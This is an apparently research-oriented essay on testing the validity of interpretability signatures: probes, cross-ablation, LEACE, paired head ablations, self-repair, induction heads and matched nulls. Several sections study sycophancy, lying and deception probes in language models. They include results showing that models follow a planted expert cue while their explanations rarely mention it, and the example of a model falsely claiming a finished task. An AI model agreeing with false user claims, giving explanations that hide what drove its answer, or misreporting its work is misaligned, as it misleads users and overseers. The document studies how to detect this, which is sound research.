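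No published study appears to have filled in a complete multitrait-multimethod matrix with activation probes, though some have filled in parts of one. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025) tested probes on one another's concepts and found near-perfect accuracy on each probe's own concept and chance accuracy on the rest, which covers several traits but only one method. Mechanistic Validity's *F03 — Convergent Validity*, a web page on standards for interpretability, compares several methods of finding the components of a circuit, which covers only one trait. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) propose a matrix for model outputs, but they give each trait its own methods, so nobody can check whether a shared method is producing the correlations.

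### A circuit shared by sycophancy and lying

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) claims that when a model agrees with a user's false belief, it has already registered the error through the same attention heads that respond to any false statement. Attention heads are units that work in parallel inside each attention module.

Pandey used two kinds of prompt built from trivia questions. In the sycophancy prompts, a user states an answer and asks whether it is correct. In the lying prompts, the model has to say whether a statement giving an answer is true or false. For each kind, Pandey ranked the attention heads by how much their output at the last token differed between wrong and right answers. In Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 were the same for both kinds of prompt, when chance would give about one. Across twelve models, the shared fraction ranged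 from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%.

Pandey also computed a mean-difference direction for each kind of prompt and compared the cosine between the directions with the cosines obtained after shuffling the labels (a permutation null). For models where Pandey reports both measures, the table also gives the AUROC of a probe trained on sycophancy prompts and tested on true and false statements.

| Model | Cosine | 95th percentile of the null | Probe AUROC |
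| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.728 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.664 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.593 | 0.44 | – |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.519 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| Phi-4 | 0.469 | 0.38 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.437 | 0.38 | – |

The null values are far above the few hundredths typical of random directions, probably because even shuffled differences fall along the few dimensions where activations vary most. Llama's 0.437 is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks, but all six cosines are unlikely to have exceeded the null by chance. The model with the highest cosine also has the lowest AUROC, so here too, cosine is a poor guide to whether two probes detect the same thing.

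The labels "sycophancy" and "lying" are broader than what the prompts test. Both comparisons vary only whether the stated answer is wrong, and Pandey takes the activations before the model replies, so a model that corrected every user would still yield a "sycophancy" direction. Pandey says that "lying" here means only a signal that distinguishes true from false assertions. In the terms of the matrix, the experiment measures one trait, the wrongness of an answer, under two question formats. The overlap is good convergent evidence for a wrong-answer signal, but the experiment doesn't compare sycophancy with lying.

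In both formats, a wrong answer also calls for a negative reply, so the shared signal could be the model preparing to say "no". Consistent with this, the direction promotes words such as "neither" and "none" at one end and "yup" and "agreed" at the other. Results from Qwen3-8B are some evidence against this explanation. The model agreed with the user's wrong answer every time, yet the probe trained on its sycophancy prompts still reached 0.85 on true and false statements. But a leaning towards "no" could have varied while staying too weak to change the reply. Asking "Am I wrong?" instead of "Am I correct?" would help separate the two explanations, because it reverses the appropriate reply while the user's answer stays wrong.

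Pandey's third set of prompts comes closer to real lying, since it tells the model to be dishonest and assert a wrong answer. The overlap with sycophancy fell to 6 of 15 heads in Gemma-2-2B and ranged from 25% to 74% across seven models. But the matched prompts tell the model to be honest, so some of these heads may respond to the instruction rather than to the lie.

Other comparisons test discriminant validity. Pandey ranked heads for agreement on matters of opinion, such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. Many of the same heads ranked highly, but the opinion direction was nearly perpendicular to the factual ones, with cosines below 0.14 in magnitude. Two tasks can therefore share many heads even when those heads write quite different information. In Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy and lying shared 41 of their top 100 sparse-autoencoder features. Sycophancy shared 24 with a test of whether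 film reviews were positive, and lying shared 32. Pandey therefore describes the shared circuit as partly general to evaluating statements, with an emphasis on factual correctness.

The causal tests show that the heads matter, but not that sycophancy and factual judgement depend on them in the same way. Zeroing the outputs of the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while factual accuracy barely changed, from 69% to 70%. If both behaviours relied on one variable in those heads, accuracy should have fallen, unless the model had another copy of the information. The same intervention lowered agreement by 61 percentage points in Qwen3-8B, which is hard to explain if the heads only signal errors. In Mistral-7B, removing the sycophancy direction did not reduce the measured gap between true and false statements, while removing the lying direction reduced sycophancy by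 14%.

Pandey's most detailed test, path patching, measures the effects of individual connections between heads. In Gemma-2-2B, these effects correlated at 0.993 between the sycophancy and lying prompts over 275 connections. This correlation makes a coincidence in the head rankings very unlikely. But the test can't separate the two traits, because it uses the same comparisons between wrong and right answers.

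Changes in training also suggest that the heads track errors more than a tendency to give in. Llama-3.3-70B has the same base weights as Llama-3.1-70B but different later training, and its sycophancy rate is 3.5%, compared with 39% for Llama-3.1-70B. The number of shared heads barely differs between the two models, at 51 and 57 of the top 72.

These results are better explained by a common component than by a single variable with two names. A more direct test would hold the error fixed and vary the behaviour. Pandey could compare wrong claims that a model accepts with those it corrects, compare instructed lies that it tells with those it doesn't, and check whether the two resulting directions still align.

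### When the variables really are related

Deception and sycophancy may overlap as behaviours, as well as in how they are measured. A model that represents a user's claim as false and agrees anyway is arguably deceiving the user. One dataset in *Telling FIBS* (2026) labels sycophantic replies as deceptive even when they flatter the user without stating a checkable falsehood. A deception probe trained on those labels should respond to sycophancy.

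Each trait may also have several parts. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) cites work by Natarajan and colleagues in which different types of deception could have different representations, though some overlapped heavily. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) found three parts of sycophancy in people's ratings of chatbots, namely uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. It also found that sycophancy correlated with perceived empathy and agreeableness, so a correlation between a sycophancy probe and an agreeableness probe could reflect a real relationship between the traits.

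Campbell and Fiske's criteria allow related traits to correlate, but traits that correlate strongly enough will fail them even if they are distinct. With t = 0.6 and m = 0.1, different traits measured by the same method correlate more strongly than one trait measured by two methods whenever the correlation between the traits, φ, is above 0.83. At φ = 0.9, for example, the two correlations are 0.64 and 0.60. Failing the criteria shows that these measures can't separate the traits on these prompts, not that there is only one trait.

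Inversely correlated measures may also reflect a single variable. In the benchmark study, models that did well on refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, which test whether a model wrongly refuses harmless ones. Desai and colleagues found that these two groups of benchmarks needed separate underlying scores more than any other pair did. But their single-score statistical model can't represent an inverse relationship unless one benchmark is scored in reverse, so much of the result might be explained by how readily a model refuses. Developers still need both kinds of benchmark, because they want a model that refuses harmful requests and answers harmless ones.

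The correlation between two traits also depends on the choice of prompts. If every sycophantic reply in a test set is also a lie, the two labels can't be separated, even if the model represents sycophancy and lying separately. Negation can confuse truth directions for the same reason, and *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) cites earlier work that separated truth from negation by adding negated statements to the training data. Similarly, *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) examines eight earlier probes and notes that some of those presented as deception probes had effectively learned from examples of lying.

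Deception and sycophancy don't always occur together. A model might falsely claim to have finished a task when nobody has expressed an opinion for it to agree with, or agree with a user's mistake because it makes the same mistake. A developer who wants to flag any kind of dishonest reply may not mind if a probe responds to both traits. But showing that the model has separate states for deception and sycophancy requires probes that give different results in situations like these.

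## Removing one signal and measuring the others again

One way to separate two signatures is to find prompts on which they disagree. Another is to keep the same prompts and change the activations. In cross-ablation, a researcher removes whatever one signature measures from the activations, lets the network finish its computation, and measures the other signatures again. Repeating this for each signature gives a matrix of how much each one drops when another is ablated.

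Suppose the claim is that a model represents its own lies. Signatures A and B are probes at layer 10, signature C is a probe at layer 20, and signature D is how often the model lies. Each number in this invented matrix is the percentage of its normal strength that a signature loses.

| What the researcher removes | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What A reads (layer 10) | 100 | 3 | 95 | 40 |
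| What B reads (layer 10) | 3 | 100 | 2 | 1 |
| What C reads (layer 20) | 0 | 0 | 100 | 42 |

The diagonal entries show whether each removal worked. If a signature is still present after we remove the signal it measures, the rest of its row gives little information. D has no row because the lies are an output, so there is no direction at a layer to remove.

C collapses when the researcher removes what A reads. The probe at layer 20 therefore depends on information already present at layer 10, and A and C should count as roughly one signature. A and B barely affect each other, so they read different things. That doesn't make B a second confirmation, since the toy network's sound and letter probes read different things too. The last column is also evidence against B, because removing the information B reads barely changes how often the model lies. B may track something incidental, such as the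 topic of the conversation.

Within one pass through the network, a change at layer 20 cannot affect layer 10, so the architecture guarantees the zeros in the bottom row. The one-way effect between A and C therefore tells us less than it would if both signatures came from the same layer. For example, if one probe uses five directions in a layer and another uses only one of those five, removing all five stops both probes from working, while removing the one may leave the larger probe mostly intact. This happens because the smaller probe reads part of what the larger one reads.

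The researcher also has to decide whether to keep the original probes or train new ones after the removal. If an original probe fails, it relied on what the researcher removed, and if a new probe succeeds, the network had another copy of the information. With either kind of probe, a drop in performance is informative only when compared with the drop from an equally large random removal.

### Three removals, three answers

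The two perpendicular probes from the earlier example have weights w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (0, 1), and their scores each have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.9. Projecting out w₁ with the usual ablation formula sets the first coordinate to zero and leaves the second unchanged. The w₂ score keeps all its variance, so the matrix would show no change in that score despite the high correlation.

A regression gives a different result. The researcher subtracts from each coordinate the part that a linear formula can predict from the w₁ score. The second coordinate, h₂, becomes h₂ − 0.9h₁, and its variance falls to 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

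Iterative nullspace projection is a third method:

1. Train a linear probe for the variable.
2. Project its direction out of the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what remains.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than guessing.

If the variable is the w₁ score, the first round removes the first coordinate. In the second round, a new probe on the second coordinate still explains 81% of the w₁ score's variance, so the method removes that coordinate too, leaving nothing.

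| Removal method | Variance left in the w₂ score | Share of the w₁ score a linear probe can still recover |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Projecting out w₁ once | 1 | 81% |
| Regression on the w₁ score | 0.19 | 0% |
| Iterative nullspace projection | 0 | 0% |

A paper could correctly report a drop of 0%, 81% or 100% for the same two probes, because the three removal methods test different things. A single projection tests whether the w₂ probe uses the direction w₁. The regression tests whether the w₂ score contains anything that the w₁ score doesn't predict, which is the closest of the three to testing whether a second signature adds information. The iterative method tests what remains after the researcher deletes every direction that helped to predict the variable, along with any other information in those directions.

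Each round of the iterative method guarantees only that the probe just removed gives every example the same score. The method stops when a new probe fails, but whether it fails depends on the data and on how well it was trained. The method can also run for many rounds. Ying and colleagues used this kind of repeated removal to find five perpendicular truth directions, each accurate by itself.

### What LEACE guarantees

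LEACE, which stands for least-squares concept erasure, extends the regression to any variable z that a researcher can measure. It guarantees linear guardedness, so no linear predictor of z beats a constant guess. For a single variable, the formula is

h′ = h − c × [v·(h − μ)] / (v·c)

Here μ is the average activation, and c lists the covariance of each coordinate with z. The weights of the best linear predictor of z are v = Σ⁻¹c, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The edit measures the variable along v and subtracts it along c. When z is the w₁ score, v is (1, 0) and c is (1, 0.9), so the formula again turns h₂ into h₂ − 0.9h₁. When z is a yes/no label, c points along the difference between the class averages.

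The method is closed-form, so it takes one calculation instead of repeated training. Of all the linear edits that achieve guardedness, it makes the smallest average squared change to the activations, so it is less likely than the iterative method to destroy unrelated information.

The guarantee covers only the kind of examples used to estimate v and c. For the ordinary nouns in the toy network, with the noise levels used earlier, v is proportional to (1, 4) and c to (2, 2). Erasing the vowel label moves both class averages to (2, 2), so the network's choice of article for ordinary nouns becomes no better than chance. But "hour" moves from (3, 1) to (3.6, 1.6) and "university" from (1, 3) to (0.4, 2.4), so the network still writes "an hour" and "a university". A researcher who tested only ordinary nouns would wrongly conclude that the erasure had removed the variable the network uses.

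Linear erasure can leave nonlinear traces of a variable, even on the original examples. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for every honest reply and either +2 or −2, equally often, for every deceptive one. Both classes average 0, so LEACE has nothing to remove, and no linear probe can get a lower cross-entropy loss than a constant prediction. Squaring the coordinate separates the classes perfectly, and the network's MLP layers can approximate a square. An attention head can also copy the variable from a token position where the researcher did not erase it. A signature that survives linear erasure may therefore still be measuring the same variable.

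For two linear probes at one layer, cross-ablation adds nothing to a covariance analysis. In the earlier example, each probe reads a ±1 label plus independent noise. After a regression removes everything that one score predicts, the other explains 17% of the label's variance, which is its unique share in the commonality analysis. Cross-ablation is more informative when the researcher removes a signal at one layer and measures a later layer or the model's replies, because the covariance matrix doesn't determine what the network will do with edited activations.

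### Removing components in pairs

Some signatures concern components, such as attention heads, instead of directions. To find out whether two components do the same job, researchers remove each one separately and then remove both:

S = joint drop − sum of the two single drops

The table shows S for two hypothetical heads. In the first three rows, the network's score falls by 1 when both heads are gone.

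| How the heads work | Drop without head 1 | Drop without head 2 | Drop without both | S |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either can do the job alone | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Each does half the job | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| The job needs both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Each adds 2, but the score can fall by at most 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |

Interchangeable heads give a positive S because each compensates when only the other is removed. A negative S means the single drops partly count the same loss twice. This can happen because the heads belong to one chain, as in the third row, or because the score saturates, as in the fourth. In both cases the two drops are partly redundant as evidence, even though neither head can replace the other.

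Rai and Ganguly (2026) use S outside language in *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a small transformer with 16 attention heads to classify jets, the sprays of particles produced by collisions in an accelerator, as coming from a top quark or from a lighter particle. The score is the log-probability of a top quark minus that of the alternative, averaged over real top-quark jets. For two heads in the first layer, the joint drop was 0.732 and the single drops summed to 2.244, so S = −1.512.

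Rai and Ganguly interpret this as redundancy and say that each head partly compensates when the other is missing. The heads' average outputs point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of 0.92, but compensation would make S positive. Saturation doesn't fit the figures either. The sums for the different pairs imply that removing one of these heads alone has an effect of 1.51 and removing the other alone has an effect of 0.73. If removing both has an effect of only 0.73, then removing the less important head undoes about half the effect of removing the more important one.

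For all four pairs of heads that share a layer, removing both heads produces the same drop as removing just one of them, to within 0.001. Real interactions could produce one such match by coincidence, but four are unlikely. The simplest explanation is that the joint test switched off only one head whenever both were in the same layer, in which case the −1.512 comes from a programming error and is not evidence about redundancy.

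The 11 pairs from different layers don't have this problem, and their values of S lie between −0.44 and +0.02. The most negative value comes from the most important first-layer head and a second-layer head. Their joint drop is 2.570, while their single drops add up to 3.011. Rai and Ganguly also found, by patching, that the first-layer head strongly affects the second-layer head's output. Part of the loss from removing the earlier head therefore probably passes through the later one, and the sum counts that part twice.

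### Layers that repair the damage

Removing something from a network also changes what the later layers do. They may partly restore the missing information, which researchers call self-repair, so a signature can survive the removal of what it depends on. Several earlier studies found self-repair after ablations. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, report that neighbouring layers partly undo each other's changes even without an ablation.

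They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream. In five of the seven model families they studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, the vectors from neighbouring layers had an average cosine similarity of about −0.2, much further from zero than would be expected for random vectors. The pattern was absent from GPT-2 and Phi. In the three models whose training they could follow, it developed during training.

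To test whether a layer reacts to the layer before it, Patrawala and colleagues multiplied the earlier layer's contribution by a factor between 0 and 2. When they doubled the contribution, the next layer opposed it more strongly. When they removed it, the next layer often added back some of what was missing, especially early in the network. They caution that complete removal puts the model in a state it never normally enters, and that the restoring effect may come from a separate self-repair mechanism.

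They also estimated how a layer responds to small changes in different directions. If a layer responds to a change Δ by adding λΔ, the change that reaches the following layer is (1 + λ)Δ. Among the directions that the previous layer used most, many values of λ were close to −1 and others were around 0.5. At λ = −1 the next layer cancels the change completely, while at 0.5 it makes the change half as large again. A cross-ablation that removed two equally important signals could therefore find no effect for one and an exaggerated effect for the other. (This is a rough guide, since the estimate holds for small changes and removing a signal is often a large one.)

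Repair can also distort S. Suppose two heads contribute separately, so that removing either would lower the score by 1 if the rest of the network didn't react. A later layer can restore up to 0.8. Each single drop is then 0.2 and the joint drop is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, so S is +0.8. This makes the heads look like backups for each other, although the later layer provides the backup.

Measuring a signature right after the removal and again several layers later helps reveal such repairs, as it revealed the fading steering effect in *Stories in Space*. A researcher can also hold later components at their original outputs during the ablation. This prevents repair but also blocks the ordinary effects passing through those components, so it measures only the direct effect. Comparing the results with and without later components held fixed is more useful than choosing one.

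### Six arguments about induction heads

Research on induction heads is the longest-running test of these ideas. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what followed it. If a text has already mentioned "Mrs Dursley", the head makes "Dursley" more likely after the next "Mrs". In the usual version, an earlier head marks each position with the preceding token, and the induction head then attends to a position marked with the current token.

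Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* that induction heads might be responsible for most in-context learning in large language models. In-context learning means using earlier parts of a prompt to predict or answer later parts, without changing the model's weights. They measured it by how much lower the model's loss, or prediction error, is at the 500th token than at the 50th. To support the proposal, they studied 34 models and gave six arguments, which they called complementary.

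| Argument | Evidence | What it mainly rests on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Timing | Induction heads form in the same stretch of training in which in-context learning jumps | The training event |
| 2. Changed architecture | A modification that makes induction easier shifts the jump | The training event |
| 3. Ablation | Removing the heads reduces in-context learning in small models | Trained small models |
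| 4. Examples | Some copying heads in a large model also translate or match abstract patterns | A few selected heads |
| 5. Mechanism | The weights of small models show how induction works | Reverse engineering of small models |
| 6. Continuity | Large models resemble small ones on the same measurements | The other arguments, especially the training event |

The event is an abrupt change early in training, roughly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. Before it, in-context learning lowered the loss by less than 0.15 nats (a unit of loss), and afterwards by about 0.4. In the same window, the heads formed, the training loss fell more steeply, and the models' pattern of losses on individual tokens began to change in a different direction. The in-context measure, the training loss and the pattern of losses all come from the same kind of data, so the four changes are not separate coincidences. Only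 the formation of the heads is measured differently.

Olsson and colleagues raised the main objection themselves. Something else, such as a general ability to combine the work of several layers, might have formed at the same time and made both induction heads and other kinds of in-context learning possible. The timing would then look the same whether or not induction heads were responsible.

The second argument relies on the same event as the first but adds evidence. Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that each head could directly compare the current token with the one before an earlier position. This let a single layer perform induction, which normally takes two. One-layer models, which had previously shown very little in-context learning, acquired it, and deeper models acquired it earlier than they had without the change. Combining layers can't explain the result in the one-layer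 models. In larger models, the change could also have helped other mechanisms, and Olsson and colleagues rated the argument as weak for those models.

The sixth argument also relies on the event. Large and small models all go through it, with similar amounts of in-context learning before and after, so Olsson and colleagues infer that the same mechanism is at work. But if a shared cause explains the timing in small models, it can also explain the timing in large ones.

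The third argument is the strongest and does not depend on timing. When Olsson and colleagues removed induction heads from trained attention-only models, which have no MLP layers, almost all the in-context learning disappeared. However, they did not ablate induction heads in their full-scale models, and their ablations used the same loss-based measure as the arguments about timing, so a flaw in that measure would affect all of these arguments. The fourth and fifth arguments show that induction heads exist, that some do more than literal copying, and how they could work, but not what share of in-context learning they account for.

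Olsson and colleagues called their case circumstantial and said the evidence was weaker for large models. Many later papers still treated induction heads as the main mechanism of in-context learning.

### Removing one kind of head and sparing the other

By 2024, other researchers had found a second kind of attention head that might explain in-context learning. These heads write a function vector, a compact representation of a task such as "give the antonym", into the residual stream. Adding the vector to a prompt with no examples can make the model perform the task. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters.

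Yin and Steinhardt gave every head two scores. The induction score is the share of attention the head pays to the right token in a repeated random sequence. For the function-vector score, they shuffled the example answers in prompts so that the examples no longer demonstrated a task. They then replaced the head's output with its average output on intact prompts and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

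Few heads were in the top 2% for both induction and function vectors. Seven of the 12 models had none, and in the other five the two sets overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the scores were related. In most models, function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vectors. Removing the top induction heads would therefore also remove some ability to carry function vectors.

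To handle this, Yin and Steinhardt skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors when they removed heads in order of induction score. When they removed heads in order of function-vector score, they skipped the top 2% for induction. They removed between 1% and 20% of all heads by replacing each head's output with its average, then tested 19 few-shot tasks, with 100 prompts per task and 10 worked examples in each prompt. For comparison, they also removed random heads.

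Without exclusion, removing either induction heads or function-vector heads hurt accuracy more than removing random heads, and removing function-vector heads hurt it the most. This agrees with earlier ablations, in which researchers attributed the loss to induction heads. With exclusion, removing induction heads from models above 1 billion parameters hurt accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss.

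They also repeated the ablations with Olsson and colleagues' loss-based measure, which completes a small cross-ablation matrix. The entries describe the larger models.

| Heads removed, with exclusion | Few-shot accuracy | Loss at token 50 minus loss at token 500 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induction heads | About the same effect as random heads | Larger effect |
| Function-vector heads | Large drop | Smaller effect |

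The two rows differ in opposite directions, so few-shot accuracy and the loss-based measure can't both measure a single ability called in-context learning. The gap on the loss-based measure was smaller in larger models. In the smallest model, both kinds of head had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt think their conclusion differs from Olsson and colleagues' mainly because of the choice of measure, and partly because of the overlap between heads and the size of the models.

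Exclusion is sensible, but it doesn't make the comparison completely fair. The induction score measures attention to random tokens, whereas the function-vector score measures how much a head helps the model answer few-shot tasks, so function-vector heads were selected for something very close to the outcome. Yin and Steinhardt used different tasks for scoring and testing, so they didn't count the same answers twice, but the tasks are of the same general type.

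The 2% cut-off also allows heads with high induction scores to count as "non-induction" heads. A function-vector head at the 95th percentile for induction is outside the top 2%, so the experiment removes it as a non-induction head, and some of the resulting damage might come from the loss of induction. Matching the removed heads on the other score would be a stricter test. The small effect of removing induction heads is harder to explain this way, because any remaining function-vector ability in those heads should have made the effect larger.

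In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads at about step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise when the induction heads appeared, so a researcher going by timing alone would again have credited them. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, so Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism. They suggest testing this by removing induction heads during training. Their ablations of finished models can't test it, because the model may have needed a head to learn a mechanism that no longer depends on that head.

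### Stronger signatures and hidden opposition

Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tried to strengthen induction rather than remove it. They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and mixed short repeated sequences of random tokens into the early training text, keeping the total computation the same. At the two smaller sizes, these models had slightly more induction heads than models trained on ordinary text alone, and the heads appeared in earlier layers. Few-shot performance did not reliably improve. At 1 billion parameters, the model trained on ordinary text alone did better on tasks like those used to find function vectors.

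Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. In the ordinary 1-billion-parameter model, accuracy on those tasks fell by 19.5% of its normal value, compared with 4.0% when they removed random heads. In the models trained with repeated sequences, it fell by 8.7% to 14.5%. This seems to contradict Yin and Steinhardt, but Sabry and Belz chose the heads by their induction scores, so the loss may come partly from removing heads that also carry function vectors, as in the ablations without exclusion. The measurements are also noisy, since removing random heads from the smallest ordinary model raised its accuracy by 17%.

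Function-vector heads also turned out to be more than one group. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) gave three Pythia models prompts with four labelled pairs of digits and asked for the label of a fifth. The labels followed a hidden rule, such as "A if the digits add up to more than 7". Wang selected heads that responded to the example labels and tested how each one affected the answer. Some, which Wang calls writers, supported the correct label, while others, called cancellers, suppressed it.

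In one setting with the 410-million-parameter model, removing the eight writers lowered the log-probability of the correct label relative to the wrong one by 0.25. Removing the six cancellers raised it by 0.29, and removing all 14 heads changed it by 0.00. Someone who only tested removing all 14 together would conclude that these heads do nothing for the task. S wouldn't reveal the mistake, because the two separate effects add up to nearly zero, which is also the effect of removing both groups.

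Removing the cancellers also improved accuracy in all six combinations of model and task, by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points. In the setting above, accuracy rose from 54.6% to 61.4%, which is still not far above guessing between two labels. Yin and Steinhardt's score ranks heads by how much they help with the right answer, so the top 2% were probably mostly writers. That would explain why removing them caused a clear loss instead of no change.

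A head's role also depends on the task. Wang found that a group of cancellers from one of the digit tasks supported the correct answer when the model gave antonyms, but still suppressed it when the model named capital cities. A matrix of drops measured on one task may therefore have the opposite signs on another.

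## Controls that remove what signatures share

Ablating a direction or patching an activation often changes a model's behaviour, whatever it represents. Suppose a researcher ablates a "deception" direction and the model's rate of lying falls by 20 percentage points. The researcher then shuffles the "deceptive" and "honest" labels, fits a new direction in the same way, ablates it, and sees a fall of 15 points. Most of the original effect may then have been unrelated to which replies were deceptive.

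The second ablation is a matched null, a control built by the same procedure as the test but with the identity of the variable removed. Only the difference between the two effects counts as evidence for the claim:

excess = Δ(test) − Δ(null)

Here Δ is the measured effect, so the excess is 5 points. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) proposes this as a standard for claims about mechanisms. The control should match the test in every other respect that could produce the effect, and the researcher should report any mismatch. If several interventions all disturb a model in some general way, all of them may look positive. Subtracting a matched null from each is meant to remove the effect of that general disturbance.

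### Random directions and shuffled labels

Many studies use an easier control, a random direction of the same length. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) studies a direction that affects whether a model declines to answer. Random directions had no clear systematic effect, and the paper concludes that the results are due to the specific orientation of the abstention direction. This conclusion is too strong because random directions are nearly perpendicular to almost anything the model represents. The control shows that an arbitrary direction would not have the same effect, but it does not rule out that another meaningful direction would.

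*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) tested whether function vectors are specific to their task. In a Llama model, the vector for the target task had an effect of 0.824, and none of four comparison directions of equal length exceeded 0.085. In a Qwen model, the target vector had an effect of 0.544 and a random direction only 0.175, but three other structured directions had effects between 0.612 and 0.665. Testing only the random direction would have made Qwen's vector look specific to its task.

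Random directions can also have an effect. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steers how a model continues stories, and one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 7.8 percentage points at the highest steering strength.

Shuffled labels are also common, but researchers have mostly used them to check a probe's accuracy. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) subtracted a probe's accuracy on random-label control tasks from its accuracy on the real task and called the difference selectivity. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), control probes for a task with two equally likely labels scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%.

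This makes memorisation a very unlikely explanation, but it can't show whether the network uses the variable, because nobody intervenes on the network with the control probe's direction. A matched null for an intervention includes that step. Méloux and colleagues used a matched null for learning when they ran the same probes on randomly initialised copies of BERT, which had learned nothing.

If the original procedure included a search, the null has to repeat the search. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) shuffled labels within matched pairs and repeated the selection 99 times. No shuffled run matched the real result, which gives a p-value of 1/100. According to the paper, passing this test doesn't prove that the selected mechanism is the only one or that its label is correct.

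### A cue that explanations rarely mention

Eftekharizadeh used matched nulls to study whether a model's explanation of an answer draws on what caused the answer. The study used 2,116 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Before each question, Eftekharizadeh added a cue, a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option.

Compared with the same questions without the cue, models chose that option more often by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 in Qwen3-8B and 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B. In Llama-3.2-1B, which Eftekharizadeh tested later, the increase was 29.7 points. Yet explanations attributed the answer to the cue in at most 1.8% of items in three of the four models, and in 6.4% in Qwen3-8B. (The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so these figures leave out any later mentions.)

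The model may be making up a plausible story from the answer alone, or the cue may influence the explanation without the model mentioning it. The text is the same in both cases, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations.

In every test, the prompt fixed the answer at the cued option, X, and asked the model why it had chosen X. A paired prompt differed only in that the cue named another wrong option, Y. Eftekharizadeh then measured how far an intervention moved the model's prediction for the first word of its explanation:

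Δ = (p* − p)·u / (p′ − p)·u

Here p is the vector of normal next-token probabilities, p* is the same vector after the intervention, and p′ is the vector when the cue names Y. The vector u is the change in log-probabilities from switching the cue from X to Y. If Δ is 1, the intervention moved the prediction as far towards the Y version as switching the cue did.

### Attribution and transport

The first signature was attribution to a few components. In Qwen3-1.7B, the 24 highest-ranked components recovered 2.42 times as much of the cue's effect on the explanation as randomly chosen components of the same kind from the same layers. But some components matter for writing any fluent text, so they would rank highly whether or not they carried information about the cue.

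On a separate set of questions, the ratio fell to 1.85, and the effect was only 0.57 times its standard deviation. Eftekharizadeh had required at least 2.0 for both in advance. The method had worked for a larger effect. With a different cue, the top 24 of 476 components recovered 91% of the cue's effect on the answer itself, 2.85 times as much as random components did.

This result shows that the measurement on explanations was too weak to support the claim, but it leaves open whether the top components were generic. Eftekharizadeh's framework requires a comparison with components of equal general importance, and the random sets matched the top components only on layer and kind.

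The second signature was transport. Eftekharizadeh patched activations from the run in which the model answered the question into the run in which it explained the answer, and Δ was 0.194. Inserting any foreign activations might have done this, so the control took them from a run whose cue named Y. Now Δ was 0.189. The two results split into a generic part and a part that depends on the cue:

generic part = (0.194 + 0.189)/2 = 0.192

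cue-specific part = (0.189 − 0.194)/2 = −0.003

If the patch had carried the cue's identity, activations from the Y run should have moved the prediction further towards Y.

Even the generic part came from a mistake in the setup. The experiment deleted the cue in one condition, which shifted all the later words. The patch therefore put activations from the cue at the positions of unrelated words. After Eftekharizadeh replaced the cue with a neutral sentence of the same length, the generic part was −0.005 and the cue-specific part −0.001, and both confidence intervals included zero. The main text calls the generic part clearly nonzero, but the appendix supports this only for a sham cue that named a nonexistent option. With only 40 questions, the test could have missed a cue-specific part as large as 2% of the effect of switching the cue.

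### The strongest case

For the third signature, Eftekharizadeh tested whether a direction could recover the cue's identity from the activations. The method treats the activation at the last token of the question prompt as the sum of a part that depends on the question and a part that depends on the cued option. Subtracting the activation for cue X from the activation for cue Y removes the question's part. A regression on many such differences gives a direction for each pair of options.

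Before looking at the effect of any intervention, Eftekharizadeh chose the layer where these directions best predicted the differences on held-out questions. On the test questions, R², the share of the squared size of the differences that the directions predicted, was between 0.94 and 0.97.

One intervention erased the activation's component along the direction, and the other replaced it with the value from the run with cue Y. The table shows Δ, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

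| Model | R² | Erasing | Replacing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.938 | 0.0000 (−0.0029 to 0.0030) | −0.0002 (−0.0007 to 0.0003) |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.972 | 0.0000 (−0.0001 to 0.0001) | 0.0001 (0.0000 to 0.0002) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.955 | 0.0028 (0.0022 to 0.0035) | 0.0000 (−0.0003 to 0.0003) |
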